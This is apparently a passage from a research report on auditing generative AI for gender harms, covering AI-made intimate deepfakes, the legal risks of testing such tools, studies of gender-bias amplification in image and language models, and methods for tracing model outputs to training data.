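| Stage | Records that may exist | What they leave unknown |
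|---|---|---|
| Base model | Download counts | What people do with their copies |
| Altered version on a sharing site | The uploader's account, a description, download counts | Which images people make with it |
| Nudify app or bot | Uploaded photos, payments, finished images | To outsiders, often who runs it and on which model |
| A user's own computer | None that anyone else can see | Whether the image exists at all, until someone shares it |
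| Platform where the image appears | The posting account, complaints | Which tool made it |

Suppose a student finds a fake nude of herself in a group chat. The chat service may be able to identify who posted it, but the image may not show which app produced it. Even if the police find the app, its operator may be anonymous, or may have combined a base model with a stranger's add-on. The stranger can say the add-on was meant for portraits. The base model's developer can point to a licence that forbids such use, and cannot see what happens to downloaded copies. The person who uploaded her photo is clearly responsible, but it is almost impossible to establish how much blame the others share, because nobody has records of more than one stage.

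UN Women's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Address Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence*, a policy brief on Asia and the Pacific, describes how this has become a business. Bots on encrypted platforms such as Telegram offer free trials, sell credits and reward users who recruit others. In South Korea, groups with thousands of members targeted women and girls at 70 universities and more than 200 schools. Only 59 of the 1,423 cases reported to South Korean police led to a conviction, though some cases may still have been in progress. UN Women says the filters at companies such as OpenAI and Adobe are progress, but most open-source models remain largely unrestricted.

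The brief's global statistics are weaker. Its claim that women are the targets of 98% of deepfakes comes from a commercial website's 2023 report, which predates many of the tools now in use. Its figures from support services are more useful as evidence of harm. A South Korean government centre for victims of digital sex crimes helped more than 10,000 people in 2024, and Australia's online safety regulator had 403 intimate images removed in a year. Both figures include cases that don't involve AI-generated images, and they leave out women who don't know that an image of them exists.

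### When a test can be a crime

An auditor who tries to fill these gaps by testing the apps directly may produce an illegal image if the test succeeds. Researchers can test for hiring bias this way without harming anyone.

According to Ofcom's February update on British law, it was already an offence to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one generated by AI. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been unlawful to create or request such an image, so an auditor might break the law even if the system refused. Testing with photographs of consenting adults should avoid that offence. Auditors have no such option for intimate images of children, which are illegal to possess whether real or artificial.

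Counting public images is also risky, because a random sample of Grok's output was likely to contain illegal images of children, and a researcher who downloaded it could then possess them. Bouchaud documented the worst outputs but did not publish them, to limit harm. Ofcom's summary does not mention researchers.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. The plan also covered extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Authorisation would protect those organisations, but a university researcher or journalist without it would face the same legal risk as before.

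### How much training data and design determine

One objection is that users can only do what a system makes possible, which depends partly on its training data. Auditors have found sexual and abusive material in public image collections, and Vergnolle cites an allegation in a lawsuit that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. If that is true, nobody could discover it from logs of users' requests. Developers can remove sexual images before training, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, to make a model worse at producing them. This protects people better when the developer keeps the weights private, because anyone who can download a model can train it further on what the developer removed.

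Design matters at least as much. xAI let any user alter a photograph from someone else's post and had Grok publish the result as a reply, where the person pictured and everyone else could see it. An auditor could have identified that risk from a description of the feature before anyone used it. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Vergnolle concludes that the company removed its safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Regulators have not yet ruled on this, but the sharp fall in sexualised images on X in mid-January suggests that restrictions could have prevented many of them.

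The Grok case supports asking for safeguard settings and design documents at least as strongly as it supports asking for logs. Logs also raise a privacy problem because they contain private conversations and the photographs that victims want deleted. For most purposes, auditors could work with totals instead: how many times users asked to alter a real person's photo, what share of those requests the filters blocked, how many people complained and how quickly the company removed the images.

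Records of use are less helpful when no user intends harm. If a chatbot advises a woman to ask for a lower salary than it would suggest to an equally qualified man, the log of her conversation will contain a polite question and a plausible answer, and nobody will have reported it as abuse.

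## Whether models exaggerate the gender bias in their training data

Some models do exaggerate the gender bias in their training data, but several well-known figures for this amplification come from comparing things that aren't alike. People often suspect amplification when a model gives skewed answers to harmless requests. The Gender Equity Policy Institute subtitled its 2026 report "When Bias Becomes Amplified".

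### The photographs of cooks

The idea got its name from *Men Also Like Shopping*, in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied programs that label photographs. They trained one program on pictures of 212 activities, with labels for who was doing what. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training pictures, but the program identified only 16% of the cooks in new pictures as men.

Averaged over all the activities, the skew grew by 5 percentage points. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, so the average reflects larger increases in a minority of them. In a second experiment, on 66 kinds of object, the skew grew by 3.6 points. The skew grew more where the training data were already lopsided.

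Training rewards a program like this for correct answers, which favours guessing the more common gender when a picture is unclear. Suppose that 67 of the cooks in 100 unclear photographs are women. A program that always answers "woman" is right 67 times, even though it reports no male cooks. Answering "woman" for a random 67% of the photographs would match the totals in the data but be right only about 56 times. Zhao and colleagues removed 40% to 48% of the amplification, with almost no loss of performance, by pushing the gender ratio for each activity or object towards its training value.

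Image generators are trained to reproduce the range of pictures in their data, not to pick the most likely answer. If a quarter of the engineers in the data are women, about a quarter of the engineers a model generates should be women too. This is why Seshadri and colleagues call amplification by generators a paradox.

A fair comparison is also harder for generators. Zhao and colleagues could assume a similar mix of women and men in their training and test photographs because they took both from the same collections. Researchers testing a generator write their own prompts, which may differ greatly from the captions the model learned from.

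### Stable Diffusion and its captions

Seshadri and colleagues examined this problem in Stable Diffusion, whose training images came from the English part of LAION-5B, a public collection. They chose 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and "A photo of an engineer at work", and generated 500 images for each combination of occupation and prompt, or 124,000 in total. As a baseline, they randomly selected 500 training images per occupation from those whose captions named it. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label gender, and kept only images with a single face that CLIP could label with at least 90% confidence.

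In this first comparison, the generated images were on average 12.57 points further from an even split than the training images. The researchers then read the captions and noticed how little they resembled the prompts. They repeated the comparison in several ways, with these results for version 1.4 of the model:

| Training images in the comparison | Prompts | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
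| Any caption that names the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Any caption that names the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

The first reduction came from how people write captions. Almost 60% of the captions stated a gender, and captions were more likely to do so when the person's gender was the less common one for the job. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. If 20 out of 100 training pictures of mechanics showed women, discarding the captions with gender words would leave about six women and 56 men. Women would be 20% of all the mechanics, but only about 10% of those with captions like "a photo of a mechanic".

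The same effect appears in the actual data for engineers. Women were 10% of the engineers the model drew from prompts without gender words, the same share as in training images whose captions didn't mention gender. They were 40% of the engineers in images whose captions did mention gender, which raised their share of all engineers in the training images to 25%. Comparing the model's 10% with that overall 25% makes it look as if the model strongly amplified the bias. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, still uses this uncorrected comparison as its example of amplification.

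The captions and prompts differed in more than gender words. "President" in a caption could mean the head of a company or a local business association, but the model's images for the word showed a head of state. To find closer matches, Seshadri and colleagues used a language model to convert each caption and prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then chose the 500 captions nearest to the prompts. Combining this with the removal of gender words gave the figure of 4.35 points.

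For the last row of the table, they used the training captions as prompts and generated ten images from each. The result of 0.68 overstates how faithful the model is to its training data, because many of the captions specified a gender, and the model drew that gender 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance alone.

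Some amplification also remained with the short prompts. It averaged 4.35 points, but was 1.11 for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The wording could even reverse the skew, since attorneys were mostly men in portraits but mostly women "at work". Seshadri and colleagues suspect that captions and prompts differ in other ways that they did not find. Another possible cause is the text encoder, the part of CLIP that Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts. OpenAI trained it on data that it has not made public, so the researchers couldn't measure how much it contributed to the skew, even though Stable Diffusion's training images were public.

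This doesn't help someone who types "engineer" and gets 10% women, but it does suggest a different repair. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use. If a developer deleted the gender words from captions, the share of women in pictures captioned just "engineer" would rise from 10% to 25%, and their share in the model's output should rise too. Adding more pictures captioned "female engineer" might do little for people who type only "engineer".

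### Amplification that captions can't explain

*Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's output with 1.83 million LAION images covering 150 occupations. It found that the model amplified the gender skew for 56% of the occupations, reduced it for 22% and stayed within four points of it for another 22%. Teachers were nearly gender-balanced in the LAION images but not in the generated ones.

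Friedrich and colleagues used CLIP to select training images by how well each picture, rather than its caption, matched the occupation. They acknowledge that this may have favoured stereotypical pictures, because CLIP itself associates men with engineering and women with caregiving. That would make the training data look more skewed than they are and hide some amplification. But the researchers also did not account for captions that mention gender, which would have the opposite effect. The 56% figure is therefore hard to interpret.

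Experiments without prompts rule out differences between prompts and captions as an explanation for amplified bias. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) describes image generators trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which 58% of the faces are female. The researchers generated 10,000 images, and the skew towards women grew as they added layers to the network. These were experimental models trained on a narrow set of pictures.

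The settings used to run a generator matter too. Programs like Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in steps, and whoever runs the program chooses how many. They also choose the guidance, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt:

guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with the prompt − w × prediction without it

A higher guidance weight w gives clearer but more typical pictures. If a model without guidance drew men as 80% of lawyers and 50% of people in general, the odds that a lawyer was a man would be 4 to 1. Setting w to 1 would roughly square those odds to 16 to 1, so men would make up 94% of the lawyers. Real generators follow this arithmetic only approximately.

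Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, tested these settings on a model they had trained on faces. Nearly all the young people in the training pictures were women, and nearly all the old people were men. With the same weights, the model exaggerated this pattern at high guidance and weakened it at low guidance with fewer steps. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, changing only the number of steps moved the share of men among lawyers between 94.9% and 98.7%. This shows that the settings affect the skew, but the researchers didn't estimate the share in LAION, so it doesn't show whether the model amplifies the skew in its training data.

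A single amplification figure therefore applies only to the settings at which the model was tested. Seshadri and colleagues did not examine the effect of settings like these, which may account for some of the skew they couldn't explain.

### OLMo and its corpus

Thaler and colleagues asked the same question about text, comparing the language model OLMo 7B with Dolma, its public training corpus. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and counted the female and male words in sentences that named the occupation. They then gave the model 23 openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber". They collected 50 responses to each opening at each of four settings for how randomly the model chose words. They also tested two post-trained versions of the model, collecting more than three million responses in total.

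Besides the change in women's share between the data and the responses, they measured the distance from an even split, which is closer to what Seshadri and colleagues used. The results differ sharply:

| | Change in women's share from Dolma (points) | Average distance from an even split (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | – | 25 |
| OLMo 7B before post-training | −8.5 | 35 |
| After training on example answers | +10.5 | 21 |
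| After further training on preferences | +27.1 | 25 |

The last version differs most from the data in its share of women, but it is exactly as far from an even split as the data is, because it wrote about women more often than men in most occupations.

Before post-training, women's share fell from Dolma to OLMo in 21 of the 22 sectors. One of these was personal care, the sector with hairdressers and nannies, where Dolma leans towards women. A model that exaggerated stereotypes would have made those jobs even more female. Instead, women's share fell by 5.6 points, which brought the sector from 8 points away from an even split to 2.

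The caption problem may have affected this result too. The openings never mentioned gender, but people who write about a woman in a male-dominated job may mention her gender, as in "female engineer". Such phrases raise women's share in Dolma without teaching the model much about who "the engineer" is likely to be. Researchers can't discard every sentence with gender words, as Seshadri and colleagues did with captions, because a sentence has no photograph to show the person's gender. But they could set aside phrases like "female engineer" and compare the responses only with sentences where a later "she" or "he" gives the gender. Thaler and colleagues did not separate these two kinds of sentence.

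In their results, the opening and the settings together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. This suggests that the choice of wording made little difference, but all the openings left gender out, so there could still be a mismatch with the training data.

The counting rules also differed. A sentence like "The plumber phoned his wife" adds one male and one female word to the count for Dolma, but the researchers discarded any model response that contained both. The first rule probably makes the data look more balanced than the second would. The researchers also had to prompt the post-trained versions differently, with instructions such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". The drop of 8.5 points may therefore result partly from the method, and the later rises may reflect the new prompts as well as the extra training.

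### Comparisons with labour statistics

Researchers who study commercial models usually can't see the training data, so many compare the output with the workforce. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested commercial image generators with 75 prompts that didn't mention gender. The scoring system came from Contreras's own company, Aymara, and agreed with a human rater on 96% of a sample.

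| Type of occupation | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| No strong stereotype | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras's conclusion that the models amplify occupational stereotypes is true of stereotypically male jobs, but in stereotypically female jobs the images were closer to an even split than the workforce is. On average, the models overrepresented men in all three groups of jobs, much as OLMo did before post-training. The share of men varied by model, from 47% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73% for Recraft V3.

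Newer models aren't reliably closer to the workforce's actual gender balance. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of Stable Diffusion with US statistics, using 8,000 images of 20 occupations. On average, women's share of the images was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the jobs. The gaps were widest in occupations that are nearly balanced in reality. SDXL was more skewed than both the older 1.5 and the newer 3 Medium. The choice of country may also matter. *BAFIS* (2026) found no increase in bias relative to German labour statistics, although earlier work had found one relative to American figures.

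Even a large gap between the output and the workforce doesn't show that the model made anything worse. The gap has two parts:

G − L = (G − T) + (T − L)

In an invented example, women hold 40% of the jobs in an occupation but make up 25% of the people in the training pictures and 20% of the people the model draws. Their share of the output is 20 points below their share of the workforce. Of that gap, 15 points arose when people took, posted and collected the pictures, and 5 arose in the model. If women had been 15% of the people in the training pictures and still 20% of the output, the total gap would be the same, but the model would have reduced the skew. Roos and colleagues warn against using "amplification" for comparisons like these, because a developer who wants to fix the gap has to know whether to change the data or the model.

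### Models that learn from other models

A small exaggeration could grow if later models learned from the output of earlier ones, as the Gender Equity Policy Institute warns. If a fraction α of the next training set is generated, women's share in that set will be:

next T = (1 − α) × T + α × G

With the figures for engineers, T is 25% and G is 10%. If a fifth of the next training set is generated, women's share falls to 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 10, or 22%. But the next model won't necessarily draw fewer women. Suppose people post the generated pictures with captions as plain as their prompts. Women were already only 10% of the engineers with plain captions, so adding pictures with the same share doesn't change that figure. The response to "engineer" will get worse with each new model only if the model also exaggerates the data when captions and prompts match.

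Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested how generated pictures affect the models later trained on them. They took about 2.8 million captioned images, replaced between 20% and 100% of them with pictures from Stable Diffusion, and trained models that match images with text. They also tested programs that write captions. Some measures of bias rose and others fell, with no consistent increase. The researchers suggest that the generated pictures may have repeated biases in the originals, or that blurry faces may have kept the new models from learning much about gender.

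Chen and colleagues' design made a feedback loop unlikely because they generated each picture from the caption of the one it replaced. Seshadri and colleagues measured only 0.68 points of amplification under that condition. Chen and colleagues assumed that people's prompts resemble ordinary captions, which is doubtful given how much the two differed in the study of Stable Diffusion. They also tested only one round of replacement.

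Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a longer loop with text. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them, repeating this for five rounds. In one version, it continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, and in the other, it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples.

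After each round, the researchers asked the model to choose between two professions for a real biography that it hadn't trained on. For each profession they calculated how much more often it was right about men than about women, then averaged the squares of these differences so that opposite gaps couldn't cancel out. A higher score means a wider gap:

| Round | 0 (real text only) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
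|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Writing from examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before a model's other abilities visibly collapse. The early rounds fit this, since the gap widened in both versions while general ability declined only a little. The later rounds are less clear. When the model wrote from examples, the gap almost returned to its starting point, probably because the model was failing altogether. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 42% to 25%, the level expected from random guessing, and a model that guesses at random treats women and men equally.

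Other measures gave mixed results. After five rounds of continuing real openings, the score on a broader test of social bias had doubled, but the model preferred stereotyped sentences about gender 56% of the time, down from 58%. The first round of training on real biographies had also widened the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, so extra training can have this effect without any generated text. The experiment measured differences in accuracy, not women's share of the output.

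Real training sets also mix human and generated material, and the researchers cite earlier work in which keeping enough human data prevented or weakened the general decline. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) reports that the change in bias in image classifiers also varied, depending on the dataset, the network and the quality of the generator. Those experiments didn't involve gender. Feedback can increase bias under some conditions, but these experiments don't show that it is already doing so in commercial models.

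### Claims that outsiders can test on a closed model

Outsiders can measure the gender balance in a closed model's output and look up the balance in the workforce, but they don't know the balance in the model's training data. In studies of commercial models, "amplifies bias" usually means that the output is more skewed than the workforce.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can outsiders test it? |
|---|---|---|
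| The output is more skewed than the workforce | Outputs and labour statistics | Yes |
| A new version is more skewed than the last | Outputs from both versions, with the same prompts | Yes, while both are available |
| The settings increase the skew | Outputs at different settings | Only if the company lets users change them |
| The output is more skewed than the training data | Training examples that resemble the prompts | No |
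| Earlier models' output made this one more biased | The generated share of the data, and a second model trained without it | No |

Testing an open model from the same family doesn't show whether a company's closed model amplifies bias. The closed model's data, guidance and hidden instructions may all differ, and any of these differences could turn amplification into reduction. A total count of women and men in the training data wouldn't be enough either. For engineers, that count gave 25% women, but the share was 10% among the examples that matched the prompt. An outsider would need the captions or sentences themselves, or a developer willing to select the relevant ones and publish the result.

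## Whether disclosed training data can explain a model's outputs

For a few models, including OLMo 3, outsiders already have everything that advocates of disclosure want from companies. Yet researchers still can't say why post-training made OLMo 3 write about women so much more often, and have only ruled out the simplest cause. Retraining a model on altered data gives the clearest answers, but it requires much more than access to the data.

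### Female characters in OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues collected 19,200 narratives from the pre-trained version of OLMo 3 7B and its three post-trained versions. Each prompt named one of 15 occupations and mentioned whether the worker had been to university. The results below come from the half of the narratives whose prompts left the worker's gender open. The prompts for the other half stated the gender, which let the researchers check the language model that labelled the characters' gender. Its labels were right 90.5% of the time.

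The last column of the table shows what each result would mean for an occupation in which the pre-trained model made half the characters female.

| Version | Odds of a female character, relative to the pre-trained model | 95% confidence interval | Female share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| After preference pairs | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
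| After rewards | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

All three intervals lie above 1, so post-training made female characters more common. But the intervals overlap so much that the last two stages may have added little. Occupation mattered far more than the stage. Compared with an artist, the odds of a female character were eight times as high for a secretary and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter.

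The researchers found a 7.7% surplus of female words across roughly 2.1 million example answers and the requests that went with them. If that surplus had raised the odds of a female output by the same proportion, a female share of 50% would have become 52%, not 70%. A classifier labelled more of the mentions of the 15 occupations as male than as female.

A count of gendered words also can't explain how post-training changed the narratives in which the prompt had fixed the subject's gender. After every stage, narratives about men were more varied in content than the pre-trained model's, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Narratives about women were only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after training on the example answers, and not significantly more varied after the later stages.

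### What the word counts leave open

The counts rule out one explanation, that OLMo 3 writes about women simply because its example answers contain far more female words. The cause could still be elsewhere in the same data, because the examples that resemble the prompts may differ from the total, as with Stable Diffusion's engineers. Suppose 10,000 example answers each describe one person. In 9,700 of them, women and men are equally common, and the other 300 are stories about a worker whose gender the user left open. If 240 of those 300 workers are women, women make up 51% of the whole set but 80% of the stories that resemble the prompts.

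The occupation labels have a more specific weakness because the classifier read the users' messages and not the answers. Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to write the answers, so the male engineers in users' messages may have had little effect on the model, and the engineers in the answers could have been mostly women.

Gadhia and colleagues did not examine the pre-training text, the preference pairs or the tasks used for rewards. In nearly all of the 84 occupations they checked, the pre-trained model already made a larger share of characters female than the share of women in the US workforce, so post-training may have strengthened an existing tendency. They also prompted the models differently. The pre-trained model had to continue a text that ended with words such as "The engineer is", while the later versions were instructed to write a narrative. That change could explain part of the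 first jump, from 1 to 2.31.

### Translations that go against the counts

Counting worked no better in a simpler setting, where the researchers knew exactly which words to count. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, studied programs that translate spoken English into Spanish, French or Italian. "I have become a student" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender in English, but Italian requires "diventata" for a woman and "diventato" for a man. The programs had learned from a single public dataset, so the researchers could calculate how common each form was:

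prevalence of the feminine form = feminine count / (feminine count + masculine count)

In the training data, the masculine form accounted for an average of 68–71% of each word's uses. One of the programs, a Transformer, still produced many feminine forms, and 85.5–92.1% of these were the form of the word that was less common in the training data. Conti and colleagues conclude that the programs learn a broader preference for masculine forms rather than copying the counts for each word.

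That percentage is less surprising than it looks, because the program's input included the speaker's voice. When a woman is speaking and most words are more common in the masculine, a correct translation will usually contain the rarer form. The Transformer produced the correct gender for 77–81% of the words that should have been feminine and 91–94% of those that should have been masculine.

The researchers learned more by removing the audio. Without it, the Transformer's average preference for masculine forms was 74–81%, higher than those forms' share of the training data. The masculine "diventato" made up 57% of the combined uses of "diventato" and "diventata" in training, but the model gave it 85% of the probability without the audio. With the audio, in one example, the model gave 99% to the feminine "diventata".

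A second type of program, the Conformer, learned from the same dataset but got only 39–50% of the feminine words right. The comparison isn't perfect, since the Transformer learned several languages at once and each Conformer learned only one. Still, such a large difference would have been hard to predict from the dataset alone. Conti and colleagues hid small parts of the recordings and found that the Transformer often picked up the speaker's gender from the sound of the word "I", which counting Italian word endings would not have shown. The programs were small and fairly old, and the tests covered only 309 to 453 words per language.

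### How influence estimates work

To count words, an auditor has to guess in advance which feature of the data matters. Training data attribution starts from an output and searches for the examples behind it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines the goal as estimating how an output would change if someone removed a training example or changed its weight. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that example:

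influence = P(output | all the data) − P(output | all the data except the example)

In a hypothetical example, a model gives "she" a probability of 0.70 after "the nurse said that". When retrained without one web page, it gives 0.69, so the page contributed 0.01. Repeating this for a billion documents would take a billion training runs. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes the approach as requiring too much computation to be practical, even for small models. Other methods retrain on random subsets of the data, but *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that they typically need tens of thousands of runs to be reliable.

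Influence functions avoid the retraining by using gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, measuring how a small change in each weight would affect the model's prediction of a given text. The researcher calculates one gradient for the output and one for each training example. If the two gradients point in a similar direction, training on that example changed the weights in a way that made that output more likely. Full influence functions also correct for how the weights interact, which requires a table so large that researchers have to approximate it.

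A simpler version leaves out the correction:

influence = η × cos(gradient of the output, gradient of the example)

Here η is the average learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. For example, a toy model with two weights might produce an output whose gradient is (3, 4). A training example with the gradient (6, 8) then has a cosine of 1 and ranks at the top, while one with the gradient (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 and looks irrelevant.

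### A search for 150 planted biographies

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, tested this simpler version on gender bias. They took 10,000 short biographies labeled with the person's occupation and added 150 biographies of female physicians relabeled as "nurse". They trained two language models on this set to predict occupations and collected 50 biased answers. They then calculated how much each biography influenced those answers and picked the 100 most influential. For comparison, they picked 100 biographies by similarity of meaning, using a standard text-matching model.

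| Method | Planted biographies among the 100 picked (precision) | Share of all 150 found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 44.7% |
| Influence, Llama-3-8B | 61% | 40.7% |
| Similarity of meaning | 50% | 33.0% |

Picking 100 biographies at random would have found one or two of the planted ones, and even a perfect method could have found at most 67% of them with that many picks. The method did well by comparison, but at least a third of the biographies it flagged had not been planted, and it missed over half of those that had.

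The team then removed the 100 flagged biographies and retrained the models. They measured bias as the share of male physicians the model recognised as physicians minus the same share for women. In Gemma, the planted data had raised this gap from 2 percentage points to 8, and the removal brought it back to 2. In Llama, the gap had risen from 4 points to 16 and fell only to 14, which could be due to chance. When they removed the biographies selected by similarity of meaning, Llama's gap grew to 28 points. Pan and colleagues suspect that this method removed useful biographies along with the biased ones.

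Auditing a real model would be harder. The planted biographies all shared one crude error, and the dataset was small enough to check completely. Real stereotypes take many forms across billions of documents, and nobody has a list of which ones are responsible, so an auditor couldn't calculate precision or recall.

### Errors and costs at full scale

Influence estimates can be quite accurate for small models. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, reports a correlation of 0.845 between its estimates and the results of retraining for GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The library also runs on OLMo 3 7B, but that doesn't show that its estimates are accurate for a model of that size. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. According to *From Reweighting to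 Rewriting* (2026), other recent work on language models found that the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed training examples or changed their weight.

*Under the Influence* (2026) is the first systematic test of influence functions on the pre-training of language models. On average, the examples that the functions ranked highest were relevant, but they did not always have the property under investigation. An example can rank highly because it shares something else with the output. For a sentence about a nurse, the top result might be a page about hospitals that mentions no women, which would not help an auditor explain why the model wrote "she".

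Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, the retraining needed to validate the attributions took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

Different attribution methods can also trace the same output to different training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company accused of bias might try several and publish the result that traces the output to the public web rather than to examples its staff wrote. An auditor could guard against this by choosing at least two methods before seeing any results.

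### Matching answers to training text

OLMoTrace avoids most of this cost by looking for shared wording instead of influence. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it links an OLMo model's answer to the model's training text:

1. It finds every longest passage in the answer that also appears word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the passages made of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
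3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and duplicate documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation.

The system searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 4.46 seconds on average because it has sorted the training text in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words. It runs on an ordinary server with 40 terabytes of storage and needs no GPU. Another language model rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

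Liu and colleagues caution against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer. The design also works poorly for gender bias, which often lies in ordinary phrases. "The nurse said she" consists of common words, so the second step would probably discard it. Even if the phrase were kept, ten documents out of many thousands wouldn't show whether "she" or "he" usually follows "the nurse said". The underlying search engine can count phrases across the whole collection. Those counts would be more useful here, but they would have the same weaknesses as Gadhia and colleagues' counts.

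Small changes in wording also make it harder to match an output to its training data. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace fell 30 to 45 points behind another method on a ranking score when the researchers changed the names inside pieces of code longer than 15 tokens. Tracing could fail in the same way if a model retold a stock story about a boss and a secretary with new names.

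### Retraining with the pronouns swapped

Researchers can show cause and effect more directly by changing the data, retraining the model and checking whether the bias changes. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pythia*, using a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. For four model sizes, they went back to a version saved with 7% of the training left and reran the rest with every masculine pronoun replaced by a feminine one. For one size, they also reran the last 21% with the same change.

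Stereotyped answers became less common in every case on WinoBias, the pronoun test. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, went from giving mostly stereotyped answers to giving mostly anti-stereotyped ones. Scores also improved on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version of it. General language ability barely declined.

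Biderman and colleagues could attribute the change in bias to the pronouns because they kept everything else the same. Two different datasets would have differed in many other ways, and even the order of the text may affect bias. But the experiment removed "he" and "his" completely, and no real dataset lacks those words. It shows that pronouns can shift a model's bias without showing how much of the original bias came from them.

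Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a narrower change to OLMo 2. They first found the professions for which the model did better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. In documents that mentioned those professions, they changed "he" to "she" for professions stereotyped as male and "she" to "he" for those stereotyped as female. This altered 4.5–12.1% of the documents in a stretch of training, but only 0.4–0.7% of the tokens. Bias fell in both directions and in both model sizes they tried.

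So a small, specific part of the data contributes to the bias, though Nadkarni and colleagues stress that it isn't the only cause. Their experiments on facts had a similar result. When they removed the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the models learned fewer of those facts. Accuracy still stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. The models may have learned the rest from earlier text or by combining several documents.

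The pronoun experiment covered only short stretches early in training, and its tests used between 18 and 91 pairs of sentences. The researchers ran each version three times because two runs on identical data gave different results. They attribute the difference to how training divides work among many chips. An auditor who retrained a model only once could mistake this variation for an effect of the data.

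### Answers written by other models

Even a perfect attribution method may trace an output to a document written by a language model. Pan and colleagues note that developers now use language models to generate fine-tuning examples. They warn that this can introduce new problems into the training data, because even carefully aligned models sometimes behave unsafely.

Disclosed training data may not explain a model's outputs if another model wrote that data. Suppose an auditor traces an open model's preference for female engineers to 3,000 stories among its example answers, all written by a commercial chatbot. The open model's developer has disclosed everything it has. To explain the preference, the auditor has to find out why the chatbot wrote about female engineers, which depends on data and post-training that another company keeps secret. If the chatbot learned partly from an earlier model,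 the auditor has to examine that model's training too. The same problem can affect preference data, because a model may have written both answers in a pair and chosen the better one.

This wouldn't stop the open model's developer from fixing the problem by rewriting the stories and retraining, but it limits how far anyone can trace the outputs of a "fully open" model. Developers could make tracing easier by recording which model and version wrote each example, and from what prompt. An auditor could then send the same prompts to the chatbot, if that version still exists, and check whether it favours women in other stories too. Gadhia and colleagues counted the words in OLMo 3's example answers but did not examine who or what had written them.

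### Which disclosures would help most

Intermediate versions of a model offer the most information for the least effort. Gadhia and colleagues found that most of the shift had appeared by the end of the first post-training stage, which they couldn't have learned from the finished OLMo 3 alone. They ran each version on a single consumer graphics card. A company can also let auditors test such versions without publishing any of its training text.

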